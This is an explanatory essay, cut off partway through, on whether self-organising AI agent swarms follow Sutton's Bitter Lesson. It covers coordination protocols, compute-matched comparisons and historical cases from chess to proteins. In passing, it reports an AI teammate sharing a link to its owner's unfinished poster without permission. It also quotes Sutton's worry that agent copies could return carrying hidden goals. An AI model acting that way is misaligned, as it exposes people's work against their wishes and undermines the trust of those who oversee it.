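# Self-Organising AI Agent Swarms and the Bitter Lesson

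## Agents, swarms and the question of who organises them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can take many steps towards a goal, such as opening a file, running a test, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Developers often put several agents on one job, and then someone or something has to decide which agent does what. People can write down the division of labour beforehand. The agents can work it out among themselves during the job, which makes them a self-organised team or, if there are very many, a self-organising swarm. A training process can also find a division of labour that no person wrote.

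Arguments about which of these works best now tend to cite the Bitter Lesson, from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods, which assume little about a problem and improve with more computation, eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own understanding of it. The lesson is bitter because years of careful work encoding that understanding matter less than extra computing power.

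Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management at the Wharton School, asked in July 2025 whether the Bitter Lesson would apply to organisations. His post *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, refers to the garbage can model from organisation theory, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers mix haphazardly and decisions often arise by chance. Firms that wanted to use AI were spending months mapping such processes first. Mollick suggested that they might be able to skip the mapping, define what a good sales report looks like, and train an AI to produce one by whatever route it found. He left open the possibility that organisations might prove too disorderly for this to work.

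He answered it a little over a year later, on 1 October 2026, in *The Dot and the Swarm*. He had been telling readers that people would have to manage agents, and had expected this to take "careful construction, akin to building a company". He now wrote that he had been wrong and that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". He changed his mind because of a run in which thousands of OpenAI's agents solved an open problem in mathematics under a coordination structure he called "remarkably thin".

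In a smaller example, he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to brainstorm ideas for his next post and pick one, using a setting that lets the model delegate. It started three agents. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences (brainstormers, researchers, a panel of readers), it started thirteen. So in the larger run a person still specified the top level of the organisation, and the model filled in the rest. The example shows that a current model will delegate when allowed to, but not whether thirteen agents had better ideas than three, or than one.

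In *The Organizational AI Gap* (30 November 2026), Mollick described AI as still a "single-player" technology, good at working for one person or under one person's direction but poor at fitting into a group of people. He cited a Google study that put an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The AI got a lot of work done, but it also posted a link to an unfinished poster that its owner had not wanted anyone to see yet. Mollick's October claim is therefore limited to agents organising other agents.

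### The terms, with one example

Suppose a company wants five agents to search the source code of one of its programs for security faults.

Each of the five consists of a model and a harness, which matches the common definition of an agent given in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The model only takes in text and puts out text. The harness is the hand-written program around it, which supplies instructions and tools, carries out the commands in the model's output, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. Some developers call the instructions and tool descriptions the scaffold and keep "harness" for the loop that runs the model, while others use the two words interchangeably.

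If one of the five agents splits up the audit, assigns parts to the others and combines their findings, it is an orchestrator and the others are subagents.

A swarm is a large group of agents working on one goal at the same time, with no fixed minimum size. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, uses the word for a group of about 10,000. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants large swarms outlawed. A swarm need not be self-organised, since a thousand agents would still be a swarm if a company scripted their every move.

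Any group also needs a coordination protocol, the rules for which agent acts when and what each can see of the others' work. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four main ones, which differ in small ways that matter a good deal in practice. Applied to five agents, they look like this:

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What an agent sees before it starts | Model calls | Longest chain of calls |
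|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | Its assignment | 6 | 2 |
| Sequential | Each picks a role, or sits out, in a fixed order | The finished work of every earlier agent | 5 | 5 |
| Broadcast | Each announces an intention, then decides | Everyone's intentions | 10 | 2 |
| Shared | All decide at once, separately | A record of roles from earlier tasks | 5 | 1 |

The last column shows the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must come one after another. Adding agents cannot shorten it. Under the Sequential protocol, the fifth auditor knows what the other four have covered but must wait for them to finish. Under the Shared protocol, no agent has to wait, but three agents may all examine the login page.

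Dochkina counts the Coordinator as structure imposed from outside because the other agents have no say in their roles. But an agent, not a person, writes those roles on the spot. If self-organised agents beat this protocol, the result shows that they outperformed an AI manager, which is weaker evidence about how they compare with teams designed by people.

### The same audit, organised three ways

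In a designed team, people fix the roles, the order of work and the communication beforehand. One agent maps the code, three more look for faults in the login, the payments and the file uploads respectively, and a fifth removes duplicates and writes the report. Two of the systems Dochkina lists work this way. ChatDev has fixed software-engineering roles in a set order, and MetaGPT turns standard operating procedures into rules for how agents communicate. The company knows in advance what each agent will do. But if the program has no file uploads and a long, badly written routine for importing customer data, one agent has nothing to do and no agent is assigned to read the routine.

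A self-organised team starts with the code, the goal and a way to communicate. One agent reads through the directories and lists jobs. Another notices that the import routine passes unchecked data to the database and adds a job for that, which a third picks up. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, supports this. A lead agent draws up a shared task list. It can assign the tasks, or its teammates can claim the next free one when they finish. A file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task at once. Teammates write to each other directly through mailboxes.

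Even here, people have designed part of the organisation. Anthropic fixes the lead for the whole session and does not let teammates start their own teams. OpenAI's equivalent feature gives the model six actions, including creating an agent, sending it a message and waiting for it, along with written instructions for using them. By default, the model can have at most three subagents active at a time. Systems can be self-organised to different degrees, so it matters which decisions an experiment left to the agents.

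With learned organisation, the company would plant faults in many code bases, run audits and score each audit by the faults it found. The planted faults act as a verifier, which is anything that can tell a correct result from a wrong one, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Training then makes the agents more likely to divide the next audit in the ways that found more faults, so nobody has to decide whether to split the job by file or by type of fault. Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a real system of this kind, in which bidding and rewards help agents learn when their contributions are useful, without an engineer or a central controller assigning every role. On several tasks, groups of agents with limited abilities outperformed a more powerful system working alone.

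Agents can be both trained to organise and self-organising. A model may learn a general skill of dividing work during training, then apply it anew to each job. Mollick's sentence about organising as something AI "can learn to do" covers both, and some current products probably combine them. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex still started further agents only when a user explicitly asked for them. By September, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT at its highest setting, Ultra, to delegate on its own initiative where parallel work would markedly improve speed or quality. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (2026), a developer's account of the feature, quotes a description of Ultra's subagents as "trained to cooperate", which suggests learned organisation but doesn't specify what the training rewarded.

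### One lesson, two opposite conclusions

Mollick's October essay applies the Bitter Lesson to the organisation chart. Lists of roles and rules about who reports to whom are human knowledge about work, written down for machines to follow. On this reading, people should keep the agents and add more, but stop writing roles and reporting rules for them.

The bitter lesson can also be used to argue against having a team of agents at all. People divide office work among specialists because nobody can read everything and time is limited, and they have carried this idea over to agents. A model that can handle the whole problem may not need other agents, in which case the computation would be better used on one stronger model, or on letting one model think for longer.

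Mollick's 2025 essay comes close to this second view. He asked two agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent, to chart the best human and computer chess ratings over time. Manus's developers had written hundreds of lines of instructions for it, including how to draw up a to-do list. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent by rewarding good final results, regardless of how it reached them. Both produced a chart, but ChatGPT agent found better sources, and when he asked for a spreadsheet version, its file worked while Manus's had errors. One task is little evidence of which product is better, and Mollick did not claim to know. His argument, which does not depend on using multiple agents, was that Manus could improve only through more craftsmanship, whereas ChatGPT agent needed only more chips and examples.

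Supporters of swarms and supporters of single models can both claim to favour the general method. Swarm supporters see adding agents as a way to spend more computation. Single-model supporters see the divisions between agents as hand-made structure that loses information, because each agent sees only its own part and has to compress its findings into messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes this second argument formally and supports it with tests on three model families. Given equal amounts of thinking, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require chaining several facts together. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also matched the computation, but found well-tuned multi-agent methods more efficient than single-agent ones. The Bitter Lesson does not settle this disagreement. It supports the single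 model if the benefit of splitting work shrinks as models improve, and the swarm if that benefit holds or grows.

Some researchers think people should keep designing how agents are organised. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, published two months after Mollick's essay, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) used ideas from research on human organisations to build a system for proving mathematical results. On 23 hard problems, with the same underlying model, independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%) and the designed, phased organisation solved 18 (78%). The sample is small, but the designed organisation's advantage over the team of four is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can now organise themselves. These figures alone do not show how much computation each arrangement used.

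### What to compare, and at what cost

Three comparisons run through this debate, and the evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another:

- **Self-organised against designed teams.** Do the same five agents find more faults when they choose their own roles, or when the company chooses for them?
- **Teams against a single agent.** Do five agents find more faults than one agent that goes through the code alone?
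- **Learned against hand-written organisation.** Does a division of labour that came out of training beat one that a person wrote?

A self-organised team could find more faults than a designed team but still fewer than a single agent. Training could also produce a rigid pipeline that leaves the agents nothing to decide during the job, which would support the case for learning but not for self-organisation.

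If each of the five agents does as much work as the lone auditor, the team uses five times the computation, which alone may explain any improvement. An equal-budget comparison gives both sides the same amount. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives results from 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark. A single run was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents who answered, read one another's answers and debated reached 71.5%, but a majority vote over the answers they gave before reading one another's reached 74.7% with less computation than the debate.

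Even the five-answer vote is a cheap rival, since agents in a debate also have to read each other's messages. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and in each round after the first every agent reads what its peers wrote in the round before. If $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens (the small units of text that models process) in one ordinary question-and-answer run, the debate uses as many tokens as

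$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers. For five agents and two rounds this is $10 + 20r$. Where answers make up half the tokens, a fair opponent for the debate is a vote over 20 answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes from this that we should credit a team with a gain only if it beats a rival that used at least as much computation. A rival that did at least as well with no more computation is enough to deny the gain.

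However, "budget" can mean several things. The same framework counts thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples and calls to outside tools, and no experiment can hold all six equal. Teams have their clearest advantage in elapsed time. Five agents reading different parts of the code at once might use as many tokens as a single agent and finish in a fraction of the time, though the critical path limits the speedup. A company that needs its audit by the morning could sensibly pay for the team even if one agent would have found the same faults for less money in a week.

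## Sutton's argument for general methods

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases its argument for general methods on 70 years of AI research. The argument has four premises, and most later disputes over the essay, including the one about agents, concern whether all four hold in the case at hand.

### The four premises

Sutton begins with the cost of computation, which falls exponentially, as it still does for AI hardware. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling roughly every 21 months. It also estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the P100 of 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. The price of a given result has fallen even faster, because models improve as well as chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach,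 Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for leading models.

Researchers work as if the amount of computation were fixed. This is nearly true within a single project, and if computers will not get faster before the project ends, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Sutton objects that much more computation becomes available only slightly after the typical project finishes.

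Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but he argues that the gains then level off and the knowledge starts to hinder progress. Encoding it takes time away from methods that scale, researchers become attached to their approach, and the special cases make it harder for a program to use large amounts of computation. In the security audit example, a company that writes forty rules for spotting faults gets a tool that finds forty kinds of fault. A faster computer runs the same rules sooner, but people have to write another rule before the tool can find another kind of fault.

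According to Sutton, search and learning do not have this ceiling, or at least nobody has found it. Search means generating possibilities and checking where they lead. A chess program considers its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, and more computation lets it look further ahead. Learning means adjusting a program based on examples or results, and more computation allows more examples and a larger network. The two also work together, because a program that has learned to estimate how good a position is can stop searching earlier.

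Sutton therefore ends the essay by advising researchers to build in the methods that can discover things, which he calls "meta-methods", and leave out the discoveries themselves. For a code audit, this would mean building a process that tries splitting the work by file, by feature and by the path data takes through the program, then keeps whichever split finds the most faults, rather than building in the rule "split the audit by file".

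Sutton includes "multiple agents" in his list of things not to build into AI systems, along with space, objects and symmetries. He was writing about how a mind represents the world, so the item concerns hand-written theories of how other agents behave and has little to do with how many agents a developer should run.

### When the general method overtakes

As an invented example, suppose a hand-built method scores $60 + 2x$ on some test and a general method scores $30 + 6x$, where $x$ is the number of times computation has doubled. The general method starts 30 points behind and gains 4 points on the hand-built method with each doubling, so their scores are equal at $x = 30/4 = 7.5$, when computation has grown by a factor of $2^{7.5}$, or about 181.

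| Doublings | Computation | Hand-built | General | Years, at one doubling per 18 months | Years, at two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4× | 64 | 42 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 32× | 70 | 60 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 181× | 75 | 75 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 80 | 90 | 15 | 5 |

Eighteen months is the traditional figure, and Sutton still used it in July 2026 in 金's (2026) Chinese-language interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. At Epoch AI's figure of 21 months, the crossing would take 13 years. An organisation can get there sooner by also spending more each year.

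The result is very sensitive to the slopes. If the general method gained 4 points per doubling instead of 6, the crossing would come after 15 doublings, at about 33,000 times the starting computation. At 18 months per doubling, that would take more than 22 years.

The general method may never overtake the hand-built one, or may do so too late. If computation stops growing after five doublings, the hand-built method stays ahead, 70 to 60. If the general method levels off at 70, it never catches up, because the hand-built method has already passed 73 by then. At the slower pace, someone who needs a working product in three years is choosing between 64 from the hand-built method and 42 from the general one.

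Noam Brown, who works on reasoning and multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave developers similar advice in a June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He expected scale to make most harnesses unnecessary. He thought developers should still build one if it helps them today, but should not spend six months on something that might be obsolete six months later.

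The example also assumes that the general method has the steeper slope, which is not always so. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Turning a molecule round does not change its energy. A designer can build this symmetry into the network or leave the network to learn it from data. For every design they tried, the error $L$ fell as a power of the training computation $C$:

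$$L(C) \approx F\,C^{-\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ was larger for designs with more of the symmetry built in, so they pulled further ahead as computation grew. This is the reverse of what the invented example assumes, and symmetries are on Sutton's list of things not to build in. The models were small enough to fit on one graphics processor, and the trend might not continue at much larger sizes. But Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, had also found networks with built-in symmetry ahead at every computation budget they tested, on a different problem involving colliding rigid bodies.

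### Whether anything could show it false

Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. In rough notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen asks whether that means 5 years, 20 or 100. Without a date, the claim gives no guidance on what to build in the next decade. It is also hard to refute, since a supporter can answer any success for human knowledge by saying that not enough time has passed.

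Nielsen had two further objections. First, some of Sutton's own examples are hybrids, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which combined enormous search with thousands of hand-chosen features. Second, Sutton picks his examples from AI. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and in factoring large numbers, better algorithms that came from human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these as non-AI problems just defines the counterexamples away. Since Nielsen wrote, AI systems have begun to write a good deal of software and find algorithms themselves, so the division between human understanding and computation is less clean, though the finished calculator still runs on ordinary code. He concluded that the lesson is a "heuristic model", useful to keep in mind but no substitute for trying things out.

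In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would survive the arrival of human-level AI. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next 70 years. Earlier in the interview, he had agreed with Patel's milder reading of the lesson, that hand-tuning works but scales much worse than computation.

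On that reading, the lesson can be shown to be wrong. The test is to name a task, a rate of growth in computation and a date, and then check whether the general method has caught up by then. The molecule experiments are a test of this kind, and the lesson fails over the range they cover. The claim that general methods "ultimately" win can't be tested this way because it sets no date.

### Whether language models fit

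Sutton doubts that the essay is a reason to build ever larger language models, although many people cite it as one. He told Patel that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses.

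Patel asked why one could not start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into it. He is generalising from earlier cases, so his argument is only as strong as the resemblance between language models and systems such as hand-written chess rules. That resemblance is loose, because a learning method extracted the contents of the language model from text.

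The dispute also shows how easily the lesson fits opposite outcomes. Supporters of language models will count it as a win for computation if those models stay ahead, and Sutton will do the same if something else overtakes them.

Sutton wants a system that tries things and sees what works, which requires a goal. In his view, predicting the next word is not a goal because it changes nothing in the world. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof. By that standard, a language model trained further by rewarding correct results is somewhat closer to what he wants, although it still stops learning when training ends.

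In his public statements in 2026, Sutton criticised current AI methods but saw promise in agents. He left Keen Technologies in July to found Oak Lab, and *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But in the interview with 金, he described the arrival of agents as a turning point that lets the field return to learning from experience, after some years of what he regards as an excessive focus on human data.

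### Whether self-organisation is a general method

Mollick sums up the Bitter Lesson as the discovery that problems can be solved by "the brute force of better machine learning systems and more AI". His main precedent for organisation is prompting. People used to write long chains of prompts to lead a model through a task step by step, until newer models became better at planning the steps themselves.

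"Better machine learning" is not the same as "more AI", and "let the agents organise themselves" can mean at least three things: a developer adds more agents, a developer lets an already trained model improvise a structure for the job, or a laboratory trains models on teamwork. Sutton sets three conditions for a method: it keeps improving as computation grows, people have not supplied its content, and it finds that content by search or learning. In the 2025 interview he adds that the system needs a goal, so that it can tell better from worse.

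**Adding agents** uses more computation, but that alone does not satisfy the first condition, because the extra computation has to keep paying off. Sometimes it does. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$ and a verifier recognises success, then $n$ independent attempts succeed with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p = 5\%$, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. Making repeated attempts is search in Sutton's sense and needs no organisation, but it can't help with a problem that no single attempt could solve. Without a verifier, someone has to choose among the answers, perhaps by a vote, which picks the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

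*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) cites the argument that a team of communicating agents has an advantage only if the benefits of coordination exceed the overhead of communication. According to *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), repeated sampling from one strong agent achieves much of the gain from coordination on the usual benchmarks, and a team can do worse than the same models working alone on an equal budget. The same paper points out that a benchmark one agent can already solve cannot show the benefits of dividing the work. The results are therefore evidence against adding agents for ordinary test questions, but weaker evidence about jobs too large for one agent.

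Sutton asked Patel whether an AI that gets more computing power should use it to make itself more capable or to send a copy to learn something on the other side of the planet and report back. He said he was not sure. He also worried about what he called corruption, since whatever the copy brings back might contain viruses or hidden goals.

**Improvising a structure** does better on the second condition, since no person writes the roles. Brown saw reasoning models remove a similar need for human design. Before these models, developers built elaborate systems that called a model many times to imitate reasoning. He told Latent Space that once reasoning models arrived, those systems often made results worse.

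But if the model's ideas about organising agents come from its training text, they are largely human ideas about management, such as team leads, reviewers and stand-up meetings. People have then supplied the content through text instead of code, which is Sutton's objection to language models in general. A model with fixed weights also doesn't learn from a badly organised job. It can detect halfway through that two agents are doing the same work and reassign one of them, which is a small search within the job, but it will start the next job with the same tendencies unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again. Improvised organisation improves when the underlying model does, so the general method at work is training the model.

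*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considers the hypothesis that a capable enough model constructs its own procedures and leaves little for developers to add. A small change to the harness, a rule called stop-and-report, still raised average scores on a maze test and on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Its effects on command-line tasks were small and mixed. Earlier work by the same team had found that a stronger model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than the version of the agent used. Both findings are consistent with hand-written structure still helping, though less than it used to.

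A harness may always have some value. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model can carry out every step of a harness and still be unable to represent the computation that the steps perform together. Some of the work then has to happen outside the model, in a loop that calls it repeatedly. A person doesn't have to write that loop, since an agent could write it too.

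**Training for teamwork** fits Sutton's conditions best, because more computation allows more attempts at dividing the work and the reward shows which attempts helped. Sutton's closest recent proposal concerns a single agent. In a July 2026 talk, reported in Chinese by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he said that the power to define subproblems should pass entirely to the agent, but that nobody can yet build the full design. Defining subproblems is most of what a manager of agents does.

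Existing systems give the learner much less freedom than that. *EvoMAS* (2026) trains a workflow using only the final reward, but its designers fixed the number of layers at three and supplied the four or seven kinds of agent it can use. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) searched through 28,568 workflows on 26 tasks with automatic checks and found, among other things, that agents with a shared memory did better than agents in a debate. This finding came from search, though on puzzles without tools and with one family of models. A developer who now writes "use a shared memory" into every system is again building in a discovery instead of leaving the choice to search.

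There is a second reason for caution about how well teamwork training will scale. Chess and Go programs improved by playing against themselves, which gave them an endless supply of well-matched opponents. Brown told Latent Space that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which is the goal in Go, but that it offers no such guarantee for cooperation. A laboratory that trains a team has to find useful tasks, a way to score them, and a way to tell which of fifty agents deserves credit for the result.

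How much of this is available depends on the kind of work. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) argues that the Bitter Lesson applies most strongly where data is abundant, such as in building a common type of web application, and that people should still impose structure on novel, high-level tasks. Mathematics complicates that division because a proof checker can score even an entirely new proof, so a verifier seems to matter more here than familiarity. A corporate reorganisation has neither, because it happens once, the results take years to appear, and people disagree about whether it worked.

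Nielsen also quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, however, who thought the lesson applies more in fields where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. The symmetry of a molecule is exact, and building it into a model helps. Knowledge about how to divide work among agents is mostly advice, much of it drawn from workplaces where people get tired, forget things and cannot be copied. A method that learns from results is more likely to outperform this kind of human knowledge than other kinds, provided that somebody can measure the results.

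## The historical record for and against the Bitter Lesson

Sutton draws his lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition, where general methods had prevailed by the time he wrote in 2019. These cases still show which kinds of human design disappeared and which stayed. Competition mathematics, protein structure prediction and the harnesses around language models have since added cases, some of which fit the lesson less well.

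### Chess and Go

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It ran on 30 machines, each with 16 chips built only for chess, and examined about 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalls the dismay of researchers who had spent years trying to use knowledge of chess to reduce the amount of search. They dismissed the result as brute force and said that people did not play that way.

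Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge, because its designers tried to build in every idea about judging a position that they could find in chess books. Nielsen puts the number of features at roughly 8,000. One of them, he explains, applied to a rook behind a pawn, which normally blocks it. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file. That rule was critical in the second game of the match. Deep Blue used search for much of the work of deciding which moves deserved attention, but people still defined what made a position good.

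Go took about 20 years longer than chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned first from the games of strong human players and then from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human games and won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then removed most of what was specific to Go and applied the resulting program, AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

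AlphaZero has a single neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. A search then tries out many continuations, favouring moves that look good and that it has not yet visited often. The share of visits each move receives, $\pi$, is usually a better guide than $p$, because it reflects what the search found further ahead. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

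$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second shrinks as its first guess about moves gets closer to the search's choice. The third keeps the weights small. Better guesses improve the next search, which gives the network better targets, so the program can keep using computation to improve without relying on human judgments about chess.

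Silver and colleagues played 100 games against a leading program in each field:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory and had to spend exactly a minute on each move. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match under more usual conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. "Brute force" describes AlphaZero's training better than its play. Training used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games, but in play AlphaZero looked at about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million.

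The programmers still made some design choices by hand. They supplied the rules, laid out the input as a grid to match the board, set a maximum game length and scaled the random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. At least one of these choices mattered little. When they replaced the grid of possible moves with a plain list in chess and shogi, training was slightly slower and the result almost identical. But each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, so the training method is general but the trained network is not. Training for teamwork could have the same limit. A team that learned to divide up code audits might have to start again on legal research.

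Researchers had tried learning in chess long before AlphaZero. NeuroChess, an early attempt, evaluated positions with a network that still relied on 175 hand-made features, and it won 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten AlphaZero's method in 1997, and a rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours on 5,000 chips, which together had a theoretical peak of about $4.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. The fastest computer of mid-1997 performed about $10^{12}$ a second, so the same training would have taken it over 400 years, or over 40 if the chips ran at only a tenth of their peak. IBM's engineers were therefore right to build in chess knowledge with the computers available at the time.

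Stockfish later recovered by borrowing from its rival. In 2020 its programmers added a small neural network to judge positions, and by early 2024 they had removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. They still write the search themselves, keeping a change only if it does well in thousands of automatic test games. Progress in these games has also come from better algorithms as well as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go and several other computing problems, which found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace regarded these estimates as optimistic, because people notice the fields that are moving fast.

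### Speech and images

In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA funded a competition in speech recognition. Many entrants encoded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton contrasts these systems with newer statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. A computer can estimate those probabilities from recordings, so more recordings and more computation give a better model. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, the most successful system in the programme, combined search with human knowledge. It understood about 95% of test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words by searching a large network of states, which contained grammar and pronunciations that people had written.

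Statistical methods dominated for decades before deep learning began to replace parts of them. In 2011, Microsoft researchers kept the hidden Markov model but used a deep neural network to match sounds to its states. This cut the share of wrong words on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model and converted audio directly to text. OpenAI's Whisper (2022), which learned from 680,000 hours of recordings, still receives sound in frequency bands spaced to match human hearing.

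The hidden Markov model was a general method that displaced hand-written knowledge in the 1970s, but its own structure was hand-made, and by the 2010s a more general method had displaced it. A coordination protocol for agents could be displaced in the same way. Letting agents claim jobs from a shared list assumes less about how work should be divided than giving them fixed roles, but the list might still limit agents that were trained to divide up work themselves.

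Image recognition before 2012 relied on features that people had designed, such as SIFT, which describes small patches of a picture in a way that changes little when the object turns or appears larger. At that year's ImageNet competition, the neural network AlexNet failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet learned its own features, but from about 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. Its designers also built in convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of the picture, so the network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

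Google's Vision Transformer (2020) removed most of that assumption too. It cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Its designers reported that it did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images but better when trained on about 300 million, as Sutton's argument predicts. Convolution's built-in knowledge had become unnecessary at that scale, but not harmful. In 2023, DeepMind researchers trained convolutional networks on a similarly large collection of images and matched Vision Transformers that had used comparable amounts of computation.

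### Competition mathematics and an open problem

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-built engine for geometric deductions. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems scored 28 out of 42 points, the level of a silver medal, but took up to three days on one problem, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

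A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit, so no translation was needed. Google had, however, given its model a collection of worked solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. Specialised systems had also improved. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. The general models had caught up with the specialised ones but did not beat the best of them.

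OpenAI (2026) announced a more striking result on 20 May. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. This exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same holds for the best possible arrangements. An OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of $n$, arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries.

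OpenAI says it used a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, equipped with a harness to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem in particular. People chose the collection of Erdős problems it worked on, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. This is one of the clearest recent cases in favour of the Bitter Lesson, though it doesn't show how the model compares with a specialised system, because OpenAI did not report one attempting the same problem. It also favours the reading of the lesson that recommends one stronger model, because no team of agents was involved.

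### Proteins, where built-in knowledge won

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting that shape from the chain was an open problem for about 50 years. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Other entrants also used deep learning, so learning alone does not explain the gap.

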